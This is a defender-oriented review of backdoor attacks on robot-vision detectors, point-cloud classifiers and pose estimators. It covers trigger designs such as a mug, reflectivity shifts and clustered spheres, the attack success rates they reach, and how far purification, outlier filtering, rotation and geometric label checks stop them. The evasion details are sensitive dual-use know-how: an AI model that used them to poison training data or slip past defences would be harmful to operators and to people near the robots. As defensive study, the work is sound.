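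1. The defender makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths each. They include noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression. A trigger that survives one kind often fails under another.
2. DiffBIR, a ready-made diffusion model for restoring photographs, repairs each copy. It redraws edges and textures according to what natural images usually look like, which should bring back real objects more faithfully than triggers.
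3. The detector runs on all the restored copies. The defender pools the boxes, groups those of the same class that lie close together, and drops any that do not belong to a dense group. The most confident box in each remaining group becomes the final detection.

The third step measures the distance between two boxes as

D = (1 − IoU) + √((Δx² + Δy²) / 2)

IoU (intersection over union) is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Δx and Δy are the distances between their centres as fractions of the image's width and height. Boxes count as neighbours if D is at most 0.5, and a group needs roughly ten boxes. This threshold is fairly low, since an object can meet it by appearing in fewer than a quarter of the 45 copies.

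Zeng and colleagues tested YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and VOC with three backdoor effects and three triggers. The chessboard was the standard trigger. They chose the other two, a Poké Ball sticker and a plain white square, to test whether an attacker who knew the method could evade it. The table gives the ASR on COCO after purification (the share of attempts in which the phantom, disappearance or class change still occurred). Before purification, the rates were 76–100%.

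| Effect | Detector | Chessboard | Poké Ball | Plain white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class change | YOLOv5 | 1.5% | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Class change | Faster R-CNN | 16.3% | 34.9% | 70.9% |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 25.4% | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 28.0% | 21.3% | 38.5% |
| Phantom | YOLOv5 | 0.0% | 29.2% | 57.0% |
| Phantom | Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 12.0% | 51.2% |

A plain white square, about the simplest trigger possible, defeated ODPure more often than not. Zeng and colleagues explain that the square has no fine texture for the corruptions to destroy, so the diffusion model may treat it as part of the scene. They state that ODPure cuts the attack success rate of such triggers by over 60%, but the cuts in their results range from 22% to 56%. This weakness matters for robots in factories, where white labels and scraps of paper are common.

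The results look much better on their other measure, mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for detectors. For the class-changing chessboard backdoor on YOLOv5 and COCO, purification raised mAP on triggered images from 0.4% to 52.0%, close to the 52.8% of a clean model. ZIP, a purifier for image classifiers that they adapted for comparison, reached only 30.6%. In several settings, mAP after purification was higher than for the clean model without it, perhaps because the restoration also removes ordinary flaws in the photographs. The main results give no separate score for purified images without a trigger, so purification's effect on accuracy in normal operation is unclear.

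Sometimes mAP recovered even though the backdoor still worked. With the white trigger on VOC, Faster R-CNN's mAP rose to 74.6%, against 79.3% for a clean model, while the ASR was still 72.6%. This is possibly because ODPure groups boxes separately for each class. If the detector gives the correct label in some copies and the attacker's in others, ODPure can keep both. One bracket could then have a "bracket" box and a "washer" box, and the pose estimator would produce two poses for a single part. Zeng and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, so it is a guess.

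ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and the diffusion model accounts for nearly all of that time. This is longer than the six seconds the bracket robot has for each pick. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the method for offline audits, dataset cleaning and remote checks until faster diffusion models make it practical on board.

Using fewer copies of each image would also save time. One copy should take about a third of a second if the time grows in proportion to the number of copies. With only the most effective corruption, a moderate blur followed by restoration, the ASR for disappearances was 30.0% on COCO, against 25.4% for the full method, and 37.4% on VOC, against 20.8%. However, a defender would not know which corruption worked best against the trigger, as the researchers did.

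Restoration is harder to omit. When Zeng and colleagues skipped it and combined the detector's predictions on the damaged copies by voting, the attack success rate on COCO was 94.5%.

### Triggers that look like ordinary objects

Most of these tests used a small flat patch that looks the same in every image. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (April 2026) described a backdoor whose trigger is a mug. They photographed the mug from many angles and pasted the pictures into COCO images at varying sizes and positions while training a DETR detector. They assume the attacker controls the whole training process. They altered 30% of the training images for attacks that change an object's predicted class, and 70% for attacks that make the detector miss an object.

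The backdoor was tested by moving the trigger across each image in steps of 50 pixels, with a random view of the mug at each position. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all positions and six attack goals, was 91.35%. A fixed patch that appeared only in the top-left corner during training averaged 20.54%, although it worked 94.37% of the time in that corner.

The contrast comes partly from how the comparison patch was trained. Chan and colleagues had already found that a chessboard trigger works about equally well at random positions if the poisoned training images also have it at random positions. The mug adds changes in viewpoint and shape. However, the pasted mug is a digital image, so the results do not show how well a real one would work under factory lighting.

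The main DETOUR experiments include no defences, so what follows is inference. Defences that move the image's contents could lose most of their effect against DETOUR. ShrinkPad, for example, shrinks an image and pads it back to its original size, which shifts a trigger away from the position the model was trained to respond to. That should help against a patch tied to one corner, but not against a mug that works as a trigger anywhere in the image.

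The mug could also be a problem for TRACE and ODPure. TRACE's stop-sign test relies on the sign covering the trigger completely, and a mug near the camera may be too large for that. ODPure relies on the diffusion model restoring real objects better than triggers, but a mug is a real object. ODPure also left more phantoms and class changes from the Poké Ball trigger than from the chessboard, which is consistent with this weakness. ODSCAN searches for one small patch, so it may also fail to reproduce an object with many different outlines. However, TRACE's background test might work rather well, because training on so many views could make the detector's response to the mug unusually steady.

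A larger trigger is not always harder to remove. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, tested a purifier called TRIM that changes only suspicious regions. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for dividing images into regions, then fills in one region at a time from its surroundings and asks the protected classifier for a new label. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. At the end, it fills in all such regions of the original image together. (Some defences for robot policies also mask local regions.)

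On CIFAR-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared triggers of 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 pixels. If these sizes refer to the original 32-by-32 images, the larger trigger covers about 5% of the picture. For a BadNets patch, TRIM reduced the ASR to 3.30% with the small trigger and 0.55% with the large one. ZIP, which purifies the whole image, reduced it to 5.56% with the small trigger but only to 39.12% with the large one. A larger trigger is easier to isolate as a separate region, but a purifier with a fixed strength can erase a small trigger and leave a larger one recognizable.

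TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because otherwise it might erase the main object. A banana or mug close to the camera could exceed this limit, and so could a trigger that the segmentation tool merges with the background. Triggers that differ from image to image were also difficult, with an ASR of 16.34% after purification. TRIM was tested only on image classifiers, with at most ten classes.

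TRIM's speed depends on how it fills the regions. A simple method takes 0.02 seconds per region and a diffusion model takes 5.87 seconds, and the larger photographs had about fifty regions each. TRIM stores the regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 photographs it had to fill only 28% of regions. This should help with a camera above a bin, which records much the same scene all day.

### Intact boxes and displaced keypoints

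A purified image can be good enough for a detector but bad for a pose estimator. *ODPure* reports mAP, counting a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. For a square box 120 pixels wide, this allows a sideways error of up to 40 pixels. The score would therefore hardly change if purification moved every edge in the image by a few pixels.

Errors of a few pixels can matter in pose estimation. Suppose a 20 cm wide bracket is one metre from the camera and appears 120 pixels wide. If purification shifts all its keypoints 3 pixels to the left, the calculated position is off by 5 mm, which many grippers could tolerate. But if blurring or a redrawn edge moves the outer keypoints inwards by 1.5 pixels on each side, PnP places the bracket about 2.6 cm too far away, which is outside the ADD limit. These figures are calculated for a simple camera, not measured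 on any purifier.

A diffusion model that purifies an image may draw a plausible edge or screw hole in slightly the wrong place, a risk that ordinary blur does not have. For DenseFusion, redrawing only the colour image could also misalign it with the depth image.

Zeng and colleagues measured how corruption affects detection, but not how it affects pose. A moderate defocus blur lowered mAP on triggered COCO images to 42.8%, and restoration raised it to 51.5%. They give mAP before the blur as 78.3%, but their other results for the same model show 52.4%. These results suggest that restoration recovers most of the lost boxes, but they don't show how accurately it recovers the details inside them.

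Neither they nor Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested a pose estimator. The closest evidence comes from *Invisibility Cloak*, where two purification methods reduced the clean accuracy of human-pose models, but those results can't be converted into centimetres of error in a robot's grasp.

A simple compromise would be to use the purified image only for detection. The pose estimator would use the resulting box to crop the original image, so purification would not shift its keypoints. Cropping would also remove any trigger outside the box. A sticker on the bracket would still reach the pose estimator, so this arrangement protects against a backdoor in the detector more than one in the estimator.

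The box would also need checking. If a backdoor shifts a 120-pixel box sideways by 20 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide, the distance D between the true and the shifted box is about 0.31. ODPure would put both in the same group and keep the one with the higher confidence. If that were the shifted box, the crop would lose a sixth of the bracket. None of the three defences was tested against a backdoor that only moves boxes.

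The methods could also work on the pose directly, although this is also untested. A defender could cover one region at a time, as TRIM does, and look for a sudden jump in the estimated pose instead of a changed label. Covering the sticker would move the bracket's reported position by four centimetres, while covering an empty part of the bin should barely move it. Because the test compares each image with an altered copy of itself, it could reveal an offset backdoor as well as a fixed-target one. But covering part of the bracket could also make the pose jump, so the test would be most reliable for regions outside the bracket's outline.

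Voting is less straightforward for poses. If a trigger survives in some restored copies and not in others, the estimated positions should form two groups four centimetres apart, which would be a useful warning. But the larger group could come from the copies that still contain the trigger, so the majority or median would not always give the right pose.

Before testing purification against a backdoor, a factory could measure how much it reduces pose accuracy. The test would need only a clean pose estimator and trigger-free images with known poses. Comparing the errors in millimetres and degrees before and after purification would show whether the robot could still grasp its parts.

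## Defences for point clouds and lidar

Many bin-picking robots have a depth camera or lidar, with or without a colour camera. Their point clouds have no texture for a diffusion model to redraw, so the image purifiers cannot be applied directly. Defenders instead delete stray points, rotate or distort the cloud, or leave parts of it out. The tests described below use classifiers that identify one object at a time, which is easier than finding its pose.

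### What a 3D trigger can be

The simplest trigger is a small cluster of added points. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) give the example of a pedestrian carrying a ball, whom the classifier labels as a car. In their main tests they added up to 32 points and chose the position using a separate classifier that the attacker trains. On ModelNet40, which contains computer-designed shapes in 40 classes, 15 altered samples among 8,843 clean ones were enough. They also attacked classifiers trained on objects from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded with lidar from a car. ASR, here the share of triggered source-class objects that the classifier assigns to the target class, was at least 87% for every attack on all three networks they tried.

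The trigger can also be a rotation of the whole object, for example by 10 degrees about one axis. This works on ModelNet40 because its shapes normally all face the same way. In a bin of jumbled brackets, the parts already lie at many angles, so a 10-degree rotation would not stand out and is unlikely to work as a trigger, though this is an inference and not a tested result.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind STRIP, describe an attack called IRBA in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*. IRBA deforms the object without adding points. It rotates and scales the cloud around several points on its surface and blends the results smoothly. A chair remains recognisable, but its legs and back are slightly warped. No single rotation undoes the change.

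Some triggers leave the shape unchanged. A lidar also records reflection intensity, which is how strongly a surface returns the laser light. SRBA, an attack from *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024), shifts this value by a set amount at some points. For computer-designed shapes, which have no intensity, it shifts the recorded direction of the surface instead. According to *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026), the 2025 attack MOBA uses a physical material with a particular reflectivity as its trigger.

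### Deleting stray points

Statistical outlier removal is a common cleaning step for point clouds, and many developers use it without any thought of backdoors. For each point, it computes the average distance dᵢ to the k nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud and deletes every point with

dᵢ > μ + α·σ

where α is a number the defender chooses. Ning and colleagues use k = 30 and α = 2.

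Suppose a scan has ten points. Nine are on a bracket and each have an average neighbour distance of 2 mm, while a stray point above it has an average of 12 mm. The mean and standard deviation of these distances are both 3 mm, so with α = 2 the limit is 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 mm and the filter removes the stray point. If the stray point is replaced by three that are each 2 mm from the other two, the filter keeps all three. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of each stray point are the other two, so its average distance is 2 mm, the same as on the bracket.

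Xiang and colleagues exploited this weakness. They filtered the test inputs of a PointNet classifier, using k = 2 and deleting points whose neighbour distance was more than 1.1 standard deviations above or below the mean, so the filter also removed unusually dense clusters. When the attackers used a ball of fixed size, the filter cut ASR from 92–95% to 2–63% on seven pairs of ModelNet40 classes. When they adjusted the spacing of the added points to match the object, ASR stayed at 81% or higher in all 27 attacks. On the KITTI objects, ASR stayed at 88–97% even with the fixed ball, perhaps because the spacing of real lidar points is so uneven that few distances fall outside the filter's limits.

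The filter is also fairly destructive. If the distances followed a normal distribution, limits of 1.1 standard deviations would delete about 27% of the points in every cloud, with or without a trigger. A classifier may still work without those points, but a pose estimator could lose the thin edges that show which way a bracket faces.

The settings matter even more for *STONE*, an attack that uses the position of a small sphere to select one of several target classes. Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) tested outlier removal against it on ShapeNetPart, a set of objects in 16 categories, using a version of the filter that deletes a fixed number of points from each cloud. ASR was close to 100% both without a defence and when the filter deleted eight points, but fell to 15–24% when it deleted ten. With two spheres instead of one, ASR was at least 99.8% at every setting they tried. Clean accuracy was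 between 94.5% and 98.9% throughout.

The sharp change between deleting eight points and deleting ten is probably due to the size of the spheres. Each sphere contains 1% of the cloud's points, or about ten if the cloud has 1,024. Deleting ten points can remove the whole sphere, while deleting eight leaves two, which the network can apparently learn to respond to. Two spheres have about twenty points, so at least ten remain after ten are deleted. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger settings might work. Gao and colleagues deleted 100 points from each cloud, which would probably have removed both spheres.

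A real object is harder to filter out. A banana next to the bracket could return hundreds of points on a continuous surface, and these would look no more like outliers than the bracket's own points. Cropping the cloud tightly around the part may work better than filtering. Xiang and colleagues kept their cluster of trigger points close to the object so that both would fall inside the same bounding box. This suggests that a tighter crop would limit where an attacker can put the trigger, although they did not test this as a defence.

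### Rotating and distorting the training data

Developers often rotate training objects at random so that the classifier learns to recognise them from any direction. This also weakens a rotation trigger if the range of rotation extends well past the trigger's angle. Gao and colleagues poisoned a training set with objects turned by 10 degrees and then varied the range of the random rotation. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.5% with rotations of up to 10 degrees, 11.7% with up to 20 degrees and 3.4% with up to 360 degrees. With the wider ranges, training includes many clean, correctly labelled objects turned by about 10 degrees, so the angle no longer predicts the attacker's label.

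A further test combined outlier removal with random rotation of up to 20 degrees, on three datasets and four networks. The attacker had altered 10% of the training set, and the attack success rate (ASR) was the share of triggered objects from all other classes that the network assigned to the target class. The defences reduced ASR from over 99% to 6–30% when the trigger was an added ball, and from 91–98% to 4–15% when it was a rotation. IRBA's ASR fell only from 90–99% to 73–99%, and it stayed above 80% in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network.

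The table shows the effect of adding more preprocessing, for a PointNet++ network on the ten classes of ModelNet10. Each row includes the steps in the rows above it, and each cell gives ASR followed by clean accuracy.

| Preprocessing during training | Added ball | Rotation by 10° | IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 93.2% | 98.3% / 92.3% | 98.1% / 93.2% |
| Outlier removal | 17.2% / 84.4% | 98.6% / 91.3% | 97.2% / 92.9% |
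| Rotation up to 20° about one axis | 11.7% / 83.1% | 8.4% / 88.8% | 96.6% / 92.4% |
| Rotation up to 360° about three axes | 28.9% / 85.7% | 13.7% / 87.5% | 72.4% / 89.9% |
| Random scaling, shifting, point dropout and jitter | 9.3% / 88.8% | 9.1% / 90.7% | 47.5% / 90.7% |

Outlier removal works against the ball trigger but not the rotation trigger, and random rotation does the opposite. Neither has much effect on IRBA. Applying all seven steps together halves IRBA's success rate, but the attack still works almost half the time, which is a serious threat.

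Clean accuracy fell most where outlier removal succeeded, from 93.2% to 84.4% for the ball trigger. The filter deletes the ball but leaves the attacker's label, so a tenth of the training set is then ordinary objects wrongly labelled "table". The filtering itself probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy hardly changed when the filter ran on IRBA's samples.

If a filter removes triggers from the training data but leaves the wrong labels, a pose estimator could learn a constant error. Suppose 10% of the bracket images have a label that is four centimetres too far left. A classifier can often still learn the correct class when a minority of labels are wrong, but a regression model trained with squared error tends towards the average label. It would place every bracket about 4 mm too far left, even with no trigger in view. This figure is calculated from the loss, not measured in an experiment,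 and it assumes that nothing else distinguishes the altered samples. It suggests that a defender who finds a trigger in a training sample should discard the whole sample rather than remove only the trigger.

A defender who knows about IRBA can add random smooth deformations to the training data. Gao and colleagues tried this with ten settings, and the attack success rate ranged from 55.4% to 90.9%. The defender knew how the attack worked but not its exact angles, scales and blending, and randomly chosen values rarely came close enough to the attacker's.

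Not all of these steps suit pose estimation. Rotating an object changes its pose but not its class, so the bracket's pose label has to be rotated with it. An added ball would rotate too, so the link between the ball and the shifted label could survive any amount of rotation. Random scaling is even less suitable, because a bracket of known size should never appear 50% larger at the same distance.

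### Triggers outside the coordinates

Geometric preprocessing is unlikely to stop a trigger in the reflection intensity. Ning and colleagues applied the same sequence of steps to KITTI objects with a PointNet classifier, this time with 5% of the training data altered. Their comparison includes MirrorAttack, which uses a network to reconstruct each object with slight distortions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

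| Trigger | No defence | Outlier removal | With rotation up to 20° | With rotation up to 360° | All seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added ball | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Whole-object rotation | 62.8% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| MirrorAttack | 86.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| IRBA | 74.3% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| SRBA (intensity) | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

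After all seven steps, IRBA's ASR was 21.6% here, compared with 47.5% in its inventors' tests. The lower poisoning rate and the sparser real scans may both have contributed to the difference. The defences also reduced clean accuracy more than in those tests, from about 86% without them to 74–80% with all seven. Most of the loss came with the full 3D rotation. Cars and pedestrians are normally upright, so a network that has to recognise them upside down loses useful information.

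Ning and colleagues also tested two of the classifier defences described earlier. STRIP could identify clouds with an added ball but not those with SRBA's trigger, because blending in points from other objects disrupts the trigger's shift in intensity. Spectral signatures gave 500 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples much the same range of scores.

The effect of adding random noise to the intensity values during training depended on how many points the attacker had altered. On KITTI, the attack success rate (ASR) was 83–84% when the trigger affected 200 to 800 of each object's 1,024 points, and 33% when it affected all of them. Clean accuracy stayed near 86%. Ning and colleagues call this defence ineffective, which is fair except when the trigger affected every point.

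An alternative is to train the network on coordinates alone, so that it cannot respond to a change in intensity. This would lose whatever accuracy the intensity adds, which may be small for a metal bracket of known shape. It would also not help if a reflective material changed which points the sensor recorded. Ning and colleagues don't report a comparison with this approach.

### Reconstructing triggers and damaging the input

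Trigger reconstruction also exists for point clouds. Xiang, the lead author of the 2021 attack, and others later developed a method that estimates a possible backdoor pattern for each source class and combines several signs into one detection score to reduce false alarms. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024), who describe the method in *CloudFort*, point out that after detecting a backdoor, the defender still has to find the poisoned samples and retrain the classifier, which takes time and requires the training data.

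In the 2021 attack, the position of the added points mattered much more than their exact arrangement. This should make such a search easier, because it may not have to reproduce the ball if it finds the right position. But a search that can only add points cannot represent a rotation, a deformation or a change in intensity. The need for a source class is another obstacle for pose, as it was for images.

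PointCRT, which Hu and others published in 2023, checks individual inputs. It corrupts a point cloud in several ways and to varying degrees, and records how stable the predicted label is. Ning and colleagues explain that the method assumes a trigger keeps forcing the attacker's label even when the rest of the object is badly corrupted. PointCRT needs no access to the model's internals or knowledge of the trigger, but Lan and colleagues note that it needs clean samples for comparison.

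Different triggers would pass this test depending on how the point cloud is damaged. Random rotation or jitter leaves the intensity unchanged, so the predicted label for a sample with SRBA's trigger might stay suspiciously stable. Blending in other objects, however, disrupted that trigger in the STRIP test. A defender should therefore use several kinds of damage, although this advice rests on predictions from how the attacks work, not on PointCRT results.

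For a pose estimator, the defender could replace the stable label with a stable relationship. If the scan is rotated by a known rotation Q, a correct estimator's answer should rotate with it. The defender can undo the rotation and compare the two answers. For a backdoor that adds a shift δ along the camera's axes, the position p + δ becomes p + Q⁻¹δ, and the two answers differ by

(Q⁻¹ − I)·δ

where I is the identity, meaning no rotation. With a camera looking straight down, a half turn about its line of sight is equivalent to turning the bin around. A shift of four centimetres to the left would become four centimetres to the right, a difference of eight centimetres. If the rotation stopped the trigger from working, the difference would still be four.

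This check would also reveal most fixed targets, because the pose they produce does not rotate with the scan. It would miss a shift along the bracket's own axes if the trigger still worked on the rotated scan, because that shift turns with the bracket. None of the work described here tests the idea on a backdoored pose estimator, and even an estimator without a backdoor will give somewhat inconsistent answers.

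### Leaving out one part at a time

CloudFort tries to recover the right label with the trigger still in the scene. It assumes that the defender has only the finished classifier, with no training data and no clean samples. The method works as follows:

1. It divides the space around the object into eight parts and makes eight copies of the cloud, each with a different part missing.
2. It repeats this with the dividing planes turned by 45 degrees about each of the three axes, for a total of 32 incomplete clouds in four groups.
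3. It classifies all 32 and decides from the pattern of labels whether the input contains a trigger.
4. If it suspects a trigger, it chooses the label whose count is closest to four. Otherwise it keeps the classifier's answer for the complete cloud.

The number four is how many copies should get the correct label when the attacker uses a small cluster. The cluster should be missing from only one copy in each group of eight, so that copy gets the correct label and the other seven get the attacker's. Over four groups, the correct label appears four times and the attacker's 28 times, so a simple majority vote would choose the attacker's label.

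Removing part of a clean object can also change its label. CloudFort therefore suspects a trigger only if the labels disagree within at least three of the four groups and there are few different labels in total. The limit is three labels if three groups disagree and four if all four do. A larger variety suggests that the missing parts have confused the classifier.

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort on ModelNet40 against the added-point attack of Xiang and colleagues, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 87% in the original tests. With CloudFort, the ASR was 0–14% for seven of eight pairs of source and target classes, across three networks. The networks classified between 75% and 100% of the triggered objects correctly.

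In the eighth pair, the attacker wanted the network to classify a car as a plant. ASR was 94% on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN. Lan and colleagues attribute these results to similarity between the two classes in the network's features. As evidence, they show a two-dimensional map of the features in which cars and plants overlap, and report an ASR of only 6% when the target was a flower pot and 18% when it was a bathtub. This explanation is plausible, but three target classes and one kind of map are limited evidence. A defender would want to know how many of the 1,560 possible ordered pairs in ModelNet40 behave like car and plant.

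CloudFort also misclassifies some clean objects. Its clean accuracy was 78.9–84.8%, which Lan and colleagues describe as relatively high. In the original attack paper, the same three designs had a clean accuracy of roughly 89–91% with a similar backdoor and no defence. The two papers trained their networks separately, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that CloudFort lowers clean accuracy by about 6 to 12 percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the rule itself, because when CloudFort wrongly flags a clean object, it tends to discard the majority label, which is usually the right one.

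Dividing the space in only one way gave a similar attack success rate of 0–15% on the seven successful pairs but reduced clean accuracy to 72.1–82.4%, so the extra divisions mainly reduce mistakes on clean objects.

Lan and colleagues tested only small-cluster triggers, which the design suits particularly well. IRBA deforms the whole object, so every copy would be deformed too. SRBA spreads its altered points across the whole surface. The two spheres in *STONE* can be in different parts of the space, and removing one would leave the other. It is unknown whether one sphere is enough to activate that backdoor, but if it is, all 32 copies could get the attacker's label.

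A version of this defence for poses would compare positions and orientations instead of labels. With an offset backdoor, 28 of the 32 poses might be 4 cm to the left of the other four. Those four should agree closely because they are all correct, whereas errors caused by missing pieces of the bracket would tend to scatter. This version is untested and would work best with parts whose pose is still recognisable when a large piece is missing.

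### From single objects to whole scenes

A lidar object detector finds the objects in a whole scene and outputs a 3D box for each one, with its class, position, size and heading. According to Parsons and Li, earlier backdoors for these detectors make objects disappear or alter their boxes. Most require the attacker to change the annotations, which a careful reviewer might notice.

Mirage leaves the annotations correct. The attacker adds a compact group of points to cars already labelled "car", and the detector learns to associate these points with cars. When a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the same trigger, the detector may report a car. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, and a defence that searches for mislabelled samples within a class would probably be of little use.

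When Mirage altered 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%), the PointPillars detector missed the pedestrian or cyclist and reported a car nearby in 73% of cases. In another 26%, it missed the person without reporting a car in their place. For comparison, Parsons and Li planted an unoptimised sphere of random points in the training data. With that sphere, the detector reported a car in 42% of cases and missed the person in the other 58%.

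The optimised trigger therefore gave the attacker more control but did not hide people more often. The backdoor may not have caused all of the disappearances. The trigger starts as a sphere of one-metre radius and adds 1,000 points where the person stands, which could confuse a clean detector too. Testing an unpoisoned detector on the same points would separate this effect from the backdoor's.

The attack also lowered the detector's average precision on clean scenes by 6.1 points. That seems a large drop for 16 altered frames with correct labels, so part of it may come from the extra training. Parsons and Li inserted all the points digitally and describe the study as a simulation, so it does not show how a manufactured object would perform.

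Outlier removal looks poorly suited to this trigger. Mirage copies each of its 250 points four times with millimetre-sized variations, so every point has very close neighbours. The usual filter deletes isolated points, so it would keep these. A filter that also removes dense clusters might catch them in an even cloud, but point spacing in a lidar scene varies with distance. If a lidar takes a reading every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres and 17 cm apart at 50 metres. A filter with a single limit for the whole scene could therefore delete distant pedestrians before a nearby trigger. This is inferred from the geometry, and a limit that varies with distance would avoid part of the problem.

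Parsons and Li report that MOBA's reflective materials worked against two lidar detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and against detectors that combine lidar with a camera. Filters and rotations that act on coordinates would not change reflectivity, and the SRBA results suggest that a reflectivity trigger would survive them. But SRBA was tested on single objects with digitally altered values, so the comparison is only indirect.

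### Triggers that only the camera records

Some detectors combine camera images with lidar data, partly because each sensor can compensate for the other's weaknesses. BadFusion shows that this combination can also give an attacker another way to attack the detector. According to Parsons and Li, the attack activates a backdoor in the 3D detector by placing a flat trigger in the camera image, without changing the lidar data.

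All the point-cloud defences above would then receive an ordinary scan. The defender would also have to check the image, with a method such as TRACE or ODPure. A bracket robot that uses DenseFusion has the same weakness in principle, because a thin yellow sticker shows clearly in the colour image but is almost invisible in the depth image.

A defender could run a separate lidar-only detector and compare its boxes with those of the combined system. A camera trigger cannot affect the lidar-only detector, so a sudden disagreement would be a warning. A reflective trigger could still fool both systems if the attacker had poisoned both. The lidar-only detector would also miss some objects that the camera finds, which could cause frequent false alarms. This check is a suggestion and has not been tested against BadFusion here.

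### Box position and heading

None of the defence results in this section cover the position or heading of bounding boxes. Outlier removal, random rotation and CloudFort were all scored on class labels, and PointCRT is also a defence for classifiers. The results therefore provide no direct evidence that these defences work against a backdoor that moves the box but leaves the class correct.

The measures used for Mirage would not fill this gap either. A misclassification counts as successful if the detector reports a car within three metres of the trigger, which is far too loose for a robot that has to avoid the car. The test for whether the detector still finds a pedestrian uses an overlap threshold of 0.5, so a pedestrian detected in the wrong place could count as one who had disappeared, although a planner might treat the two cases very differently.

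Heading errors are even easier to miss, because a box turned by exactly 180 degrees occupies the same space and still overlaps the true box by 100%. With such an error, a vehicle's planner might predict that a cyclist will move in the opposite direction, or a bin-picking gripper might close on the wrong end of a bracket.

Input filters could still help with such backdoors, because a deleted trigger has no effect on any output, whether a class or a heading. Researchers could test this on KITTI without collecting new scans, since its boxes already include a position and a heading. They would only need to report position errors in centimetres and heading errors in degrees, with and without the filter, on both triggered and clean scenes.

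## Checking pose labels and pose outputs against geometry

A defender can check a pose, whether it is a training label or a live output, by rendering the object's 3D model at that pose and comparing the result with what the camera recorded. This works because the pose, together with the model and the camera's calibration, determines which pixels the object should cover and how far away its surface should be at each of them. The check requires no knowledge of the trigger. A class label such as "bracket" fits countless images, so a defender can only check it by recognising what is in the picture.

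### Screening the training labels

Makers of pose datasets already use this check to measure how accurate their labels are. *T-LESS* (2017), a dataset of objects without texture, describes the procedure, and *HomebrewedDB* (2019) follows it:

1. Place the 3D model at the labelled pose and render a depth image, which gives a distance d_r for each pixel the object should cover.
2. At every pixel where both the rendered and the captured image have a valid depth, calculate δ = d_c − d_r, where d_c is the captured depth.
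3. Summarise δ over all the images.

In *T-LESS*, the average size of δ was under 5 mm for one depth camera and under 9 mm for another, close to the accuracy of the sensors. *HomebrewedDB* reports an average of 2 mm or less for the better camera. A label that puts a part 10 cm too far away would produce a difference of about 10 cm across the whole part, more than ten times the largest of these averages.

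The published procedure would still miss it. Both datasets exclude differences above 5 cm as outliers (3.7% of the measurements in *HomebrewedDB*), so the statistics would omit nearly every pixel of the falsely labelled part. Smaller errors would barely change the average, which would rise by only about 0.4 mm if 1% of the labels were 4 cm too far away. To find poisoned labels, a defender would have to score each labelled object separately and count the outliers instead of discarding them.

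The choice of pixels also matters. Suppose the label is 4 cm too far to the left, as in the bracket example. On a flat bracket 20 cm wide, the rendered and captured depths still agree wherever the true and false outlines overlap. At the left edge, the render shows the bracket where the camera recorded whatever lies behind it, which may be another bracket a few millimetres lower. *SporeAgent* (2022), a method for refining poses, has a score that handles this better. It covers every pixel that belongs to either the rendered object or the segmented object in the image, and gives each one

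e = (e_d + e_n) / 2, with e_d = 1 − min(1, |d_r − d_c| / τ_d)

Here e_n is a similar score for surface direction, and τ_d is the depth error at which e_d reaches zero. With the label shifted 4 cm to the left, the two outlines together are 24 cm wide and overlap for 16 cm, so the third of the pixels outside the overlap would score close to zero. The segmentation has to come from a source the attacker does not control.

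If a flat bracket is labelled 10 cm too far away, its surface direction is still correct, so the combined score would be about 0.5 instead of 0. A defender should therefore check the depth score separately.

### Why this suits poses better than clustering

Spectral signatures and activation clustering need many samples that share a label. Grouping poses into ranges to create shared labels would leave few samples in each range or mix quite different views. The geometric check compares each label with its own image, so it does not need a trained network or a majority of clean samples. It is as sensitive to one false label in 100,000 as to one in ten.

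However, label screening can only find false labels. It would find nothing in the clean-label attack that Du and colleagues tested, because every label there is accurate. Such an attack works for a fixed target but not for an offset backdoor, which has to teach the model a pose that differs from the true one. Label screening should therefore be most useful against offset backdoors, which DRMGuard would probably miss, though no one has tested this.

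### What depth and colour can each reveal

Without a depth camera, the defender can still compare the part's rendered outline with its outline in the image. The width of a part in the image is the focal length times its real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a part 5 cm wide at 60 cm spans 600 × 5 / 60 = 50 pixels. If a false pose puts it at 63 cm, the rendered part spans 47.6 pixels, a difference of 1.2 pixels on each side, which ordinary blur could hide.

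The table gives calculated values for this part, assuming that it is flat and faces the camera.

| Error in the claimed pose | Difference in the depth image | Difference in the colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm too far away | 3 cm across the part | 50 pixels wide becomes 47.6 |
| 10 cm too far away | 10 cm across the part | 50 pixels wide becomes 42.9 |
| 3 cm to the side | Only near the edges | Outline moves by 30 pixels |

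Depth images are good for detecting errors in distance, and colour images for detecting sideways errors, so a defender who has both should use both.

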